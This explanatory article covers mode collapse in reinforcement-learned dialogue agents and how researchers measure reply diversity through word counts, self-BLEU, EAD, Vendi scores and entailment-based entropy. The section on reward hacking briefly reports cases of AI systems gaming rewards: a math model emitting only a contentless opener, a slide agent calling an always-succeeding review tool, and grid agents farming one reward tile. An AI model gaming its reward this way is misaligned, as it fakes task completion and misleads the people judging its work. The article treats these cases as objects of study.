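# Reply diversity and mode collapse in dialogue agents trained on a single reward

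## Reinforcement-learned dialogue agents and what it means for replies to narrow

A dialogue agent is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most current agents are built on a language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word and so, word by word, to each possible reply. Developers often train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the agent produces replies, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Agents trained this way often undergo mode collapse, in which they come to repeat a few kinds of reply even where others would work as well.

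Suppose a user writes "Paris has a lot of culture!", an opening line from the sample conversations in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management* (Gupta, Chow and colleagues, 2023). The table gives five replies from each of two imaginary agents.

| Varied agent | Narrow agent |
|---|---|
| Which museum did you like best? | It's such a beautiful city! |
| I lived there once and still miss the bakeries. | Paris is a really beautiful city. |
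| So does Marseille, and it's cheaper. | Yes, such a beautiful place! |
| I'm glad you had a good trip. | I love it, it's so beautiful. |
| It's a beautiful city. | What did you like most about it? |

Each of the narrow agent's five replies is acceptable by itself. The problem shows only when someone compares them and sees that four give Paris the same compliment. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scoring outputs one at a time misses mode collapse because each collapsed output is good.

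The "mode" in "mode collapse" is the statistical term for a peak in a probability distribution. An early forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, applied the phrase to language models with "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns". *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a model concentrating on a small set of high-reward replies and suppressing others that are equally valid. This definition excludes desirable losses of variety, such as when an agent stops insulting people.

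### Conversation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning treats a conversation as a series of decisions. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the agent's next reply, and the reward is a score for what follows. Gupta and colleagues used the user's mood as the reward, measured by a classifier that scored the sentiment of the user's next message from −1 to 1. A second language model simulated the user, and each conversation lasted five turns.

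The agent's goal is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Gupta and colleagues set γ to 0.8, so a reward four turns away is multiplied by about 0.41, and five turns with a reward of 1 each give a total return of 3.36. Suppose that complimenting Paris earns a reward of 0.9 at once and then 0.1 on each of the four remaining turns, because the conversation stalls. Asking about museums earns 0.3 at once and 0.7 on each later turn. The compliment has a return of 1.14 and the question 1.95. If γ were zero, only the immediate reward would count, and the compliment would have the higher return.

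Training for general-purpose chat assistants usually omits this look-ahead. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard set-up treats one prompt and one reply as the whole episode, with no discounting. The score therefore doesn't reflect how a reply affects the rest of the conversation.

A policy assigns a probability to each possible reply in a given conversation. Judging by its five samples, the narrow agent's policy gives compliments a probability of 0.8 and questions 0.2. A Q-function estimates the return from sending a particular reply now. In the example above, Q is 1.14 for the compliment and 1.95 for the question.

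An agent with a Q-function can always send the top-scoring reply, or it can use softmax sampling, which draws replies at random with probabilities proportional to the exponential of Q. Softmax sampling would send the question 69% of the time and the compliment 31%. If the designer first multiplies the scores by five, the question's share rises to 98%. The selection rule therefore affects variety even when the scores keep the same order. In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) found that always sending the top-scoring reply gave "low diversity" in an agent that haggles over second-hand goods, so they switched to softmax sampling.

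In online reinforcement learning, the agent learns from conversations it has during training. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed record of past conversations, such as the haggling dialogues about 6,682 advertisements that Verma and colleagues drew on. Offline training means real users don't have to talk to an untrained agent, but the Q-function may badly overrate replies missing from the record.

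### Temperature, entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

Sampling temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more or less predictable without retraining it. A temperature below 1 favours the likelier options, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. Differences in temperature are enough to make diversity figures from different studies hard to compare. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used a temperature of 1.0 in its main experiments, while *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used 0.6.

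Entropy, −Σ p ln p summed over the options, measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The varied agent gives five kinds of reply equally often, so its entropy is 1.61, while the narrow agent's is 0.50. The exponential of entropy is easier to read because it gives an effective number of options, which is 5 for the varied agent and 1.65 for the narrow one.

An effective number can still be misleading on its own. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected metaphors about time from 15 language models. Of the 617 replies that settled on a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the rest were scattered over many small groups. The effective number of comparisons was 1.86, which could be mistaken for two about equally common comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend reading the effective number together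 with the share of the most common option.

Perplexity applies a similar idea to the words of a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's prediction of each word was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Researchers mostly use perplexity to check fluency, and they cannot tell from a low value how many different replies the agent would give.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If training turns the varied agent into the narrow one, the divergence of the new policy from the old is 1.11. It would be zero if training had changed nothing. The order matters, because the divergence of the old policy from the new is infinite, since the narrow agent gives zero probability to three kinds of reply that the varied agent uses.

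### How developers train a model to converse

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the replies in example conversations word by word. In this stage, the model, which previously only continued text, learns to answer questions and follow instructions.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies to the same prompt, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which reply people prefer. The language model then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty that grows with the language model's KL divergence from the reference model, a copy saved before this stage.

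Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred reply in each pair relative to the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a result with the known answer or running a program against tests. Replies that pass usually earn the same reward, so repeating a familiar answer earns as much as giving a new one, as d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*.

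Developers often run several of these stages in a row. Karouzos and colleagues studied three versions of the open model Olmo 3, two of which went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. When a model trained this way gives narrow replies, any of the stages may be the cause.

### Four kinds of narrowness

Complaints that a model is "repetitive" can refer to four different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

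An agent may give the same reply to many prompts. Verma and colleagues mention "I do not know" as a stock answer of agents that learn only by imitation. Reinforcement learning can produce an extreme version of this. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a model trained against a scorer that penalised wrong steps in mathematical arguments. The model ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no mathematics and therefore no mathematical errors.

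An agent may instead give nearly the same reply each time it answers one prompt, as the narrow agent does with Paris. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph-colouring puzzles, each with several valid solutions, and sampled eight answers to each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to a puzzle contained only 1.16 different solutions on average. Strictly, mode collapse means this kind of narrowness. An agent with mode collapse can still respond to its prompts, because it could have exactly one well-chosen reply for every conversation. Conversely, an agent that draws from the same ten stock lines whatever the user writes will look fairly varied on any single prompt. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF reduced variety both among replies to the same prompt and across different prompts.

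Repetition within one conversation does not by itself show that an agent's replies have narrowed. In one of the Paris conversations that Gupta and colleagues printed, the agent asks about the user's "favorite cake shop", gets a question about potato soup, and asks about the cake shop again. Verma and colleagues' haggling agent tells a buyer in two successive replies that a phone is in "mint condition". A transcript contains only one reply per turn, so it cannot show what else the agent might have sent. An agent with ten replies available can pick the same one twice, while one with a single reply per situation may never repeat itself because the situation keeps changing.

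Finally, many models may give the same answer. Jiang and colleagues asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, and two Qwen models both returned "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Schaeffer and colleagues dispute much of the evidence for convergence between models, yet in their own sample 80.5% of 750 replies compared time to a river. Each of 15 models supplied 50 of those replies, so most of the models must have favoured the river. Models that each give a narrow range of answers do not always agree with one another, however. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models collapse onto different answers, and that pooling answers from two models covered more solutions than either gave alone.

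### Mode collapse, reward hacking and exploration

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Insufficient exploration means the agent tried too few alternatives during training to learn how well they score. Either can leave an agent with very few different replies, but mode collapse can also happen without them.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe a thought experiment in which the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training tries every possible text equally often. The policy with the highest average reward still puts all its probability on the best text. If one reply scores 1.00 and another 0.99, always sending the first averages 1.00 and alternating between them averages 0.995, so maximising the average eliminates a reply that is almost as good. When several replies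 tie for best, the average stays the same however the policy divides its probability among them, so the objective allows variety but doesn't favour it.

The experiments of d'Aliberti and colleagues fit the case of ties. Before training, a small Qwen model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way. After one form of RLVR, that number fell to as low as 22. The automatic check was sound and the model could produce the alternatives, so the other two explanations are unlikely.

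Reward hacking can also cause mode collapse. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to build slide presentations and earned a small bonus for each successful step. It learned to call a review tool that always succeeded, and eventually did little else.

Poor exploration is hard to distinguish from collapse because both can leave a model with few distinct replies at the end of training. In a grid game in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models moved back and forth over a single arrow tile to collect its reward instead of completing laps. They had settled on the nearest reward before looking for a better one. *SAGE* (2026) treats exploration as the core difficulty of RLVR in general, arguing that training mostly reinforces ways of reasoning that the model already had. Collapse can also reduce exploration. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*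 (2025) found that once a model had narrowed its answers on questions it could solve, it also tried fewer different answers on questions it had not solved. To tell the two problems apart, it helps to know whether the missing replies appeared earlier in training and then vanished, which points to collapse, or never appeared.

### The claim about single objectives and intent experts

Gupta and colleagues wrote that dialogue agents trained by offline reinforcement learning tend to lack variety, citing the haggling agent of Verma and colleagues. They blamed possible reward hacking and "optimization of a single objective". They proposed instead a mixture of experts, made up of a general language model and nine sub-models, each trained to produce replies with one intent, such as empathy, optimism or questioning. At every turn, each of the ten models generates five replies, and a dialogue manager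 picks one of the fifty. They argued that an agent built this way produces replies with different intents "by design".

This claim covers both a cause and a cure, and the cited evidence for the cause is thin. Verma and colleagues remarked on low diversity only once, without measuring it, and the remark was about always sending the top-scoring reply. They did not attribute the problem to having one objective. Both agents also maximise a single number. Verma and colleagues trained theirs on sale prices, with a penalty for failed deals, and Gupta and colleagues trained theirs on user sentiment.

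The newer agent differs in that it chooses intent as a separate step. The experts guarantee a varied list of candidates, but the dialogue manager chooses from that list to maximize a single reward, and it could settle on the cheerful expert at every turn. Testing whether this design keeps replies from narrowing therefore requires counting the intents of the replies the agent sends, not those of the candidates the experts propose.

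## Measuring diversity by counting words and phrases

Most researchers measure diversity by counting words and phrases, because deciding the purpose of each reply takes judgement. The best-known count comes from a study of dialogue agents trained without a reward.

### Dull replies before any reward

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained neural networks by likelihood, adjusting each one to make the replies in recorded human conversations as probable as possible, much as supervised fine-tuning does today. One network was trained on 23 million Twitter exchanges and another on film subtitles. Given "What is your name?", the subtitle network ranked "I don't know" above "My name is Robert". Four stock lines, including "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies, although only 0.45% of its training sentences contained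 "I don't know".

Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the way probability is divided among specific answers. Suppose that 10% of people who hear the question reply "I don't know" and the other 90% are split evenly among 90 different names. Each name then has a probability of 1%, so an agent that always sends the most probable reply will never give a name. An agent that sampled its replies at random would sometimes give one. Li and colleagues knew this, but they preferred to replace the objective rather than add noise to a poor one.

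Their replacement, maximum mutual information, favours replies that are more probable after this message than they are in general:

score = log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

The weight λ sets how heavily the score penalises replies that are common in general. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.10 after the question and 0.05 in general, while "My name is John" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.0005 in general. With λ at zero, "I don't know" scores higher, at −2.30 against −3.91. With λ at 0.5, "My name is John" scores higher, at −0.11 against −0.81.

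Li and colleagues left the training unchanged and used the new score only to choose replies. Applied directly, the formula also penalised fluent sentences, because these are common too, so the researchers limited the penalty to the first few words of a reply. In a second version, the ordinary network generated a long list of candidate replies, and another network, trained to predict the message from the reply, helped to rerank them. "I don't know" scored badly on this second measure because it could follow almost any question.

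On Twitter messages, the second version raised distinct-2, a measure of phrase variety explained below, from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges, who were told to prefer specific replies, liked its replies slightly better than the ordinary network's. They preferred them by a wider margin to those of an older system built on machine translation, even though that system had a higher distinct-2 of 0.351. The method was meant to find one good reply per message, so it helps an agent that says the same thing to everyone, but it was not designed to vary the replies to a single message.

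A dialogue agent can give dull replies before any reinforcement learning, so dull replies afterward are weak evidence that the reward caused them unless researchers also tested the model before that training.

### Distinct-n and n-gram entropy

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of replies divided by the total number of n-grams. Take these three replies:

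- I don't know
- I don't know either
- I really don't know

The replies contain 11 words, of which five are distinct, so distinct-1 is 5/11, or 0.45. They contain eight two-word phrases, of which five are distinct, so distinct-2 is 5/8, or 0.63. Li and colleagues divided both counts by the number of words, which would make distinct-2 0.45 as well. More recent papers, such as *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), divide by the number of n-grams.

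All three replies say the same thing, and repeating a meaning in more varied words scores even higher. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (Zhang, Galley and colleagues, 2018) lists four equivalent, uninformative replies: "I don't know", "I haven't a clue", "I haven't the foggiest" and "I couldn't tell you". Ten of their 11 two-word phrases are different, which gives a distinct-2 of 0.91.

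Distinct-n also doesn't measure how evenly a text uses its words. Two 100-word texts that each contain ten different words both have a distinct-1 of 0.10, even if one uses every word ten times and the other uses one word 91 times and the rest once each. N-gram entropy captures the difference by applying the entropy formula to each n-gram's share of the text. The even text has a word entropy of 2.30 and the lopsided one 0.50. For the three "I don't know" replies, the entropy of two-word phrases is 1.49. This gives an effective number of 4.5 phrases rather than five, because "don't know" appears three times.

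The number of different words in a text and the entropy of its words can move in opposite directions. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, repeatedly trained GPT-2, an early language model, on its own output. After nine rounds, samples of 13,000 words contained 24% fewer different words, which indicates a loss of diversity. But the most common words had also become less dominant, so the chance that two words picked at random from the text would match had nearly halved. An entropy based on that chance would therefore show a gain in diversity.

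### Self-BLEU

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a sentence's n-grams also appear in one or more reference sentences, with a penalty for sentences that are too short. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned it into a diversity measure called self-BLEU by scoring each generated sentence against all the others and averaging the results. A high self-BLEU means the sentences share many phrases, so a lower score indicates more diversity. Some papers report 1 minus self-BLEU so that higher means more diverse.

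In the example above, "I don't know either" shares three of its four words and two of its three two-word phrases with the other replies. Its score, using words and two-word phrases, is √(3/4 × 2/3) = 0.71. "I really don't know" scores 0.50, and "I don't know" scores 0.72 after the penalty for being short. The average is 0.64. Zhang and colleagues' four refusals score only 0.20, so they are also the more varied set by self-BLEU.

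Zhu and colleagues proposed self-BLEU to detect mode collapse. They compared text generators, several of which were trained to fool a second network that told real sentences from generated ones. With phrases of up to five words, a generator trained by likelihood had a self-BLEU of 0.408 and LeakGAN had 0.780, which they took as a sign of serious collapse. They did not check this against another measure of collapse, and the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites later work that found self-BLEU weak at detecting it. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) also points out that a model producing random words would get a perfect score.

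### Why longer text scores lower

The three "I don't know" replies have a higher distinct-2 than the improved Twitter agent of Li and colleagues, whichever divisor is used, because they contain much less text. They total eleven words, which leaves little room for repetition, while the Twitter agent had to answer more than 2,000 test messages.

Suppose an agent picks every word at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 equally likely words. Its habits never change, but its distinct-1 depends on how much it writes:

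| Words written | Different words expected | Distinct-1 | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Each extra word adds one to the total, but it adds to the count of different words only if it is new, so the ratio of different words to total words tends to fall as a text gets longer. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) recounts that psychologists who used the same ratio to study children's speech ran into this problem long before dialogue researchers did.

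The last column shows their remedy, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). It divides the number of different words, N, by the number expected from a random writer who produces the same amount of text:

EAD = N / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and C is the number of words written. In a comparison of ten dialogue methods, two had the same distinct-1 score, 2.35, but one wrote longer replies. The method with longer replies scored higher on EAD, 5.23 to 4.80, and human raters also ranked it higher.

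The correction is imperfect because real writers use some words far more than others. Liu and colleagues found that EAD stayed steady across lengths on subtitles and Reddit posts but still fell on longer Twitter texts. It also barely changes the scores of small samples. With the vocabulary size of 30,522 that they recommend, ten replies of 20 words each have an expected count of 199.3 different words out of 200, and dividing by 199.3 instead of 200 changes the score by 0.3%.

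Entropy has the opposite bias, against short texts, because it cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the number of words, which is 2.3 for ten words and 6.9 for 1,000. Srivastava avoids both biases by cutting texts to the same length before comparing them.

### One prompt or a whole test set

Researchers apply these formulas to two kinds of reply sets. Some sample several replies to one prompt, score that set, and average the scores over prompts. Others take one reply to each prompt in a test set and score them all together. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) calls the first "Multi-Response Diversity" and the second "Test Set Diversity".

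The choice can reverse a ranking. Imagine 100 prompts and two agents whose replies are all two words long. The tailored agent has a single reply for each prompt, and no two of its replies share a word. The stock agent has ten replies, also with no words in common, and picks one at random whatever the prompt. Their distinct-1 scores are:

| Agent | Ten replies per prompt, averaged over prompts | One reply per prompt, pooled |
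|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Stock | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The tailored agent gets the maximum pooled score despite its mode collapse, and the stock agent gets the higher per-prompt score even though it ignores its prompts. Han, Kim and Chang (2022) object to scoring each prompt separately because of the second problem in *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*.

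Srivastava's data contain a similar reversal. In one set of runs, the text became less repetitive within each 100-word stretch, where the share of different words rose from 0.746 to 0.841 over nine rounds of training. Over the same rounds, the number of different words in the text as a whole fell by 43%.

### Agreement with human judgement

Three studies compared these counts with people's ratings of diversity. The third, *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019), is by a different group from the Gupta and colleagues who built the agent with intent experts. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when a measure puts the replies in the same order as the raters, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and negative when they tend to disagree. For self-BLEU, the sign is reversed so that a positive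 number still means agreement.

| Study | What raters judged | Distinct-n | Other count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, everyday dialogues | Variety of words | 0.42 | EAD: 0.62 |
| Liu and colleagues, subtitles | Variety of words | 0.62 | EAD: 0.65 |
| Han and colleagues | Overall diversity | 0.38 | Entropy: 0.67 |
| Gupta, Mehri and colleagues | Differences in meaning | −0.13 to 0.02 | Self-BLEU: −0.15 to −0.08 |

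Much of the spread probably comes from the instructions given to raters. Liu and colleagues told raters to judge how many different words each set used and to allow for length, which is close to a description of EAD. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues had raters mark the appropriate replies and then score how much the replies differed in meaning. With that question, the agreement disappeared. Entropy does better than distinct-n in the figures from Han and colleagues, but their eight combinations of model and sampling method are too few to settle the matter.

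Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether a measure could recover how a set of replies was produced. They first varied a model's sampling temperature. On dialogue, the correlation with temperature was 0.89 for distinct-n and 0.81 for human raters. They then paid people to write five replies with different content and to reword one of those replies five times. On this test, the correlation was 0.34 for distinct-n and 0.63 for human raters.

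Distinct-2 can miss a lack of variety in meaning, as an example from Tevet and Berant shows. They compare two sets of replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The first ranges from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?", and the second has five ways of saying "not much". The first set scores 1.00 and the second 0.93. Both scores are near the maximum because people seldom repeat a phrase when they are trying to reword something. Tevet and Berant went on to build McDiv, a benchmark for testing measures of diversity in meaning.

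Distinct-n is a reasonable way to detect when a model has started to repeat its wording, but a high score is poor evidence that its replies differ in content.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

All four measures are still in use. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) both sample ten outputs per prompt and report distinct-n, EAD and self-BLEU. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses word entropy alongside distinct-n and EAD. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), which tests choosing an intent before wording a reply, uses self-BLEU to cross-check a meaning-based measure of diversity.

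EAD is less effective than its reputation suggests. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "length-independent", despite the decline that Liu and colleagues saw on Twitter. With ten outputs per prompt, its correction makes almost no difference unless the outputs are very long. For two-word phrases, the two papers that sample ten outputs square the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 50,000 would give 2.5 billion possible phrases, so the correction would have practically no effect.

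Pooled scores are also still in use. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports a distinct-2 above 0.22 and a self-BLEU below 0.02 for a whole collection of user queries, as evidence that the queries do not follow templates. That distinct-2 is about a third of the score for the three "I don't know" replies, so the number means little without the size of the collection.

No standard measure of diversity has emerged. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared existing scores and recommended three that overlap little with one another: self-BLEU, the repetition of long phrases, and the compression ratio. The compression ratio measures how much a file-compression program can shrink the text, and repetitive text shrinks more.

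Small choices in preparing the data can affect a diversity score as much as the formula does. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) scores the replies to each dialogue separately, after removing exact duplicates. Suppose an agent replies to the same dialogue ten times, saying "I don't know" nine times and "Tell me more" once. Its distinct-1 is 0.20 with the duplicates included and 1.00 without them.

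## Measuring diversity of meaning and intent

A good measure of diversity in meaning would give a low score to the pair "I don't know" and "I haven't the foggiest", which mean the same thing but share only the word "I". Some measures start from a similarity score for each pair of replies. Others sort replies into groups and calculate how evenly the replies are spread across them.

### Distance between embeddings

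A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from a sentence. Researchers train the network so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean pairwise distance of a set of replies is

distance = average of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)] over all pairs of replies

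where eᵢ is the embedding of reply i. Tevet and Berant point out that the same averaging turns any score for the similarity of two sentences into a measure of diversity.

If the network gives a similarity of 0.9 to every pair of the replies "I don't know", "I don't know either" and "I really don't know", their mean distance is 0.10. This is low but not zero, because embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning.

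The average also becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. The table shows this for 16 replies split evenly into different numbers of kinds, with a similarity of 1 within each kind and 0 between kinds.

| Kinds of reply | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 8 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16 |

Doubling the number of kinds from two to four raises the mean distance by 0.27, but going from eight to sixteen raises it by only 0.07.

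### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed the measure in the last column, which borrows the effective number of species from ecology. The calculation starts with a square table, K, that holds the similarity of every reply to every other, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing K by the number of replies, n, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ, are never negative and add up to 1. They describe how the variation in the set divides among independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

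Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If the replies within each group are equivalent and replies from different groups have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the replies. An agent that gives 80% compliments and 20% questions would then score 1.65, the same as the effective number in the first section. Partly similar replies score between equivalent replies and entirely different ones. Two replies with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and score 1.75. The three "I don't know" replies, with pairwise similarities of 0.9, score 1.34.

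The Vendi score also depends on whether replies vary in several ways independently. Suppose two replies have a similarity of 1 if they share both topic and form, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. One agent gives two questions about museums and two statements about food. A second agent gives one question and one statement on each topic. The mean distance between replies is 0.67 for both agents, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second, whose topic and form vary independently.

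*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting to the Vendi score, called the order, that controls how much rare replies count. If nine replies out of ten are the same and the tenth is unrelated, the score is 1.60 at order 0.5, 1.38 at the standard order of 1, and 1.11 at infinite order. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

A Vendi score means little unless the reader knows which similarity function it uses. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* therefore compares systems only under the same embedding network. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the main conclusions about which methods did better held across five embedding networks. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* lists the Vendi score as a semantic measure but computes similarity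 from shared n-grams, so its score measures wording.

### NLI diversity

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is neutral. Stasaski and Hearst apply an NLI model to every pair of replies to one message, in both directions. They add 1 for each contradiction, subtract 1 for each entailment and ignore neutral pairs:

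NLI diversity = contradictions − entailments

Five replies give 20 comparisons, so the score runs from −20 to 20. The three "I don't know" replies give six comparisons, and if the model labels them all as entailments, the score is −6. Because the formula adds rather than averages, scores are comparable only between sets with the same number of replies. In a second version, neutral pairs also count as 1. A third version, confidence NLI diversity, replaces each 1 or −1 with the probability the model assigned to its label.

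The basic formula rewards disagreement more than range. Suppose an agent answers a question about a film with three versions of "I loved it" and two of "I hated it". That produces 12 contradictions and 8 entailments, for a score of 4. Five replies on unrelated subjects would be neutral toward one another and score 0. Questions are also difficult to score, since "Which museum did you like best?" asserts nothing that another reply could contradict.

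Stasaski and Hearst's data suggest that contradictions contribute little to the measure. On sets that people wrote to differ either in content or only in wording, human ratings of diversity had a rank correlation of −0.65 with the number of entailments and 0.46 with the number of contradictions. The confidence version, which uses both, reached 0.64, about the same as counting only entailments and reversing the sign.

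Later papers use the same name for different formulas. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* bases its version on average probabilities, and lower values mean more diversity. Karouzos and colleagues report an NLI-based score alongside embedding distance and the Vendi score, but omit the NLI-based score for programming tasks, where entailment between outputs has no clear meaning.

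### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy uses entailment to form groups. Two replies belong together if each entails the other, which makes them paraphrases. The measure is the entropy of the groups' shares:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

where p(g) is the fraction of replies in group g. The three "I don't know" replies form one group with a share of 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, their semantic entropy is 0. *Intent Factored Generation* prompts a language model to decide which replies entail each other, and found that the results were consistent across different choices of judge.

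Like n-gram entropy, semantic entropy has a maximum that depends on sample size. For n replies the maximum is ln n, reached when no two replies share a meaning, which gives 2.30 for 10 replies and 2.71 for 15. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) compares 24 outputs at a time, so its maximum is 3.18. A score of 2.30 would therefore be the highest possible in a study that compares 10 replies, but with 24 outputs it would be equivalent to ten equally common meanings.

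This ceiling also hides differences between agents. If one agent has 20 equally likely meanings and another has 200, their true entropies are 3.00 and 5.30, but samples of ten replies would give average estimates of 2.01 and 2.27. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared estimates from 5 to 100 samples with a reference value based on 100 samples and the model's own probabilities, and found that the usual small samples underestimate entropy. The problem is least serious for a badly collapsed agent, because a few samples are enough to find most of its meanings.

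Strict grouping can also exaggerate variety. "I lived in Paris" does not entail "I lived in Paris for two years", so the two form separate groups and count as no more alike than two unrelated replies. Embedding distance would put them close together.

### Sem-Ent and Han's objection

Han and colleagues named their measure Sem-Ent, short for "semantic entropy", but it works differently. They computed an embedding for each reply in a collection of human dialogues and used the k-means algorithm, which places nearby points together, to divide the replies into 20 clusters. To score an agent, they take one reply to each message in a test set, assign each to a cluster, and calculate the entropy of the clusters' shares:

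Sem-Ent = −Σ p(j) ln p(j)

where p(j) is the fraction of the agent's replies in cluster j. With 20 clusters, the maximum is ln 20, or 3.00. An ordinary dialogue model scored 2.55, which corresponds to 12.8 equally common clusters.

They object that NLI diversity overrates agents like the stock agent in the previous section, which ignores its prompts, because it scores one message at a time. We can test this with three imaginary agents, which are the stock agent, the tailored agent and a responsive one. Each agent's replies cover the same 20 kinds, and each kind gets its own cluster. For a fair comparison, the table uses entropy both for many replies to a single message and for one random reply to each message in a large test set.

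| Agent | Kinds of reply to each message | Entropy per message | Entropy over the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | One, depending on the message | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Stock | The same 20 every time | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Responsive | Five, depending on the message | 1.61 | 3.00 |

The per-message score again favours the stock agent, but Han and colleagues' remedy of pooling gives all three agents the maximum score. Pooling reveals a stock agent only if the agent always sends its most probable reply, because then any variety across the test set must come from the messages. Han and colleagues generated replies that way in their main experiments, so their argument holds there, but it fails for agents that sample their replies.

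Using both scores solves the problem. Subtracting the entropy per message from the entropy over the test set gives 3.00 for the tailored agent, 0 for the stock agent and 1.39 for the responsive one. This difference, called mutual information, measures how strongly the message determines the kind of reply. Han and colleagues suggest using Sem-Ent and NLI diversity together. The per-message score matters most for studying mode collapse, and *Forty Shades of Blue* normally computes diversity for each prompt before averaging.

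Comparing conversations can reveal a fault that no single transcript shows. Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024), in *Cohesive Conversations*, studied 290 dialogues among 25 simulated villagers and found that nearly everyone ended up talking about "collaboration". They reasoned that a person shouldn't discuss the same thing with everyone, so they devised "Agent Diversity", which is 1 minus the normalised similarity between one character's dialogues. It rose from 0.454 in the original simulation to 0.502 after they added a system that detected and rewrote faulty lines.

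### Why none of these measures counts intents

Two replies can have different meanings and the same intent. "Which museum did you like best?" and "Did you try the bakeries?" are both questions meant to keep the user talking, but semantic entropy puts them in separate groups. The narrow Paris agent in the first section gave four compliments and a question. The entropy of these replies is 0.50 when they are grouped by intent. Grouping them strictly by meaning raises it to 0.95, because "I love it, it's so beautiful" adds a feeling that the other compliments lack and so needs its own group.

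Embedding clusters do not correspond to intents. The most common cluster in Han and colleagues' data included "You're welcome", "Bye" and "What's up?", which are a response to thanks, a farewell and a greeting. An agent could therefore vary its intents without changing its Sem-Ent.

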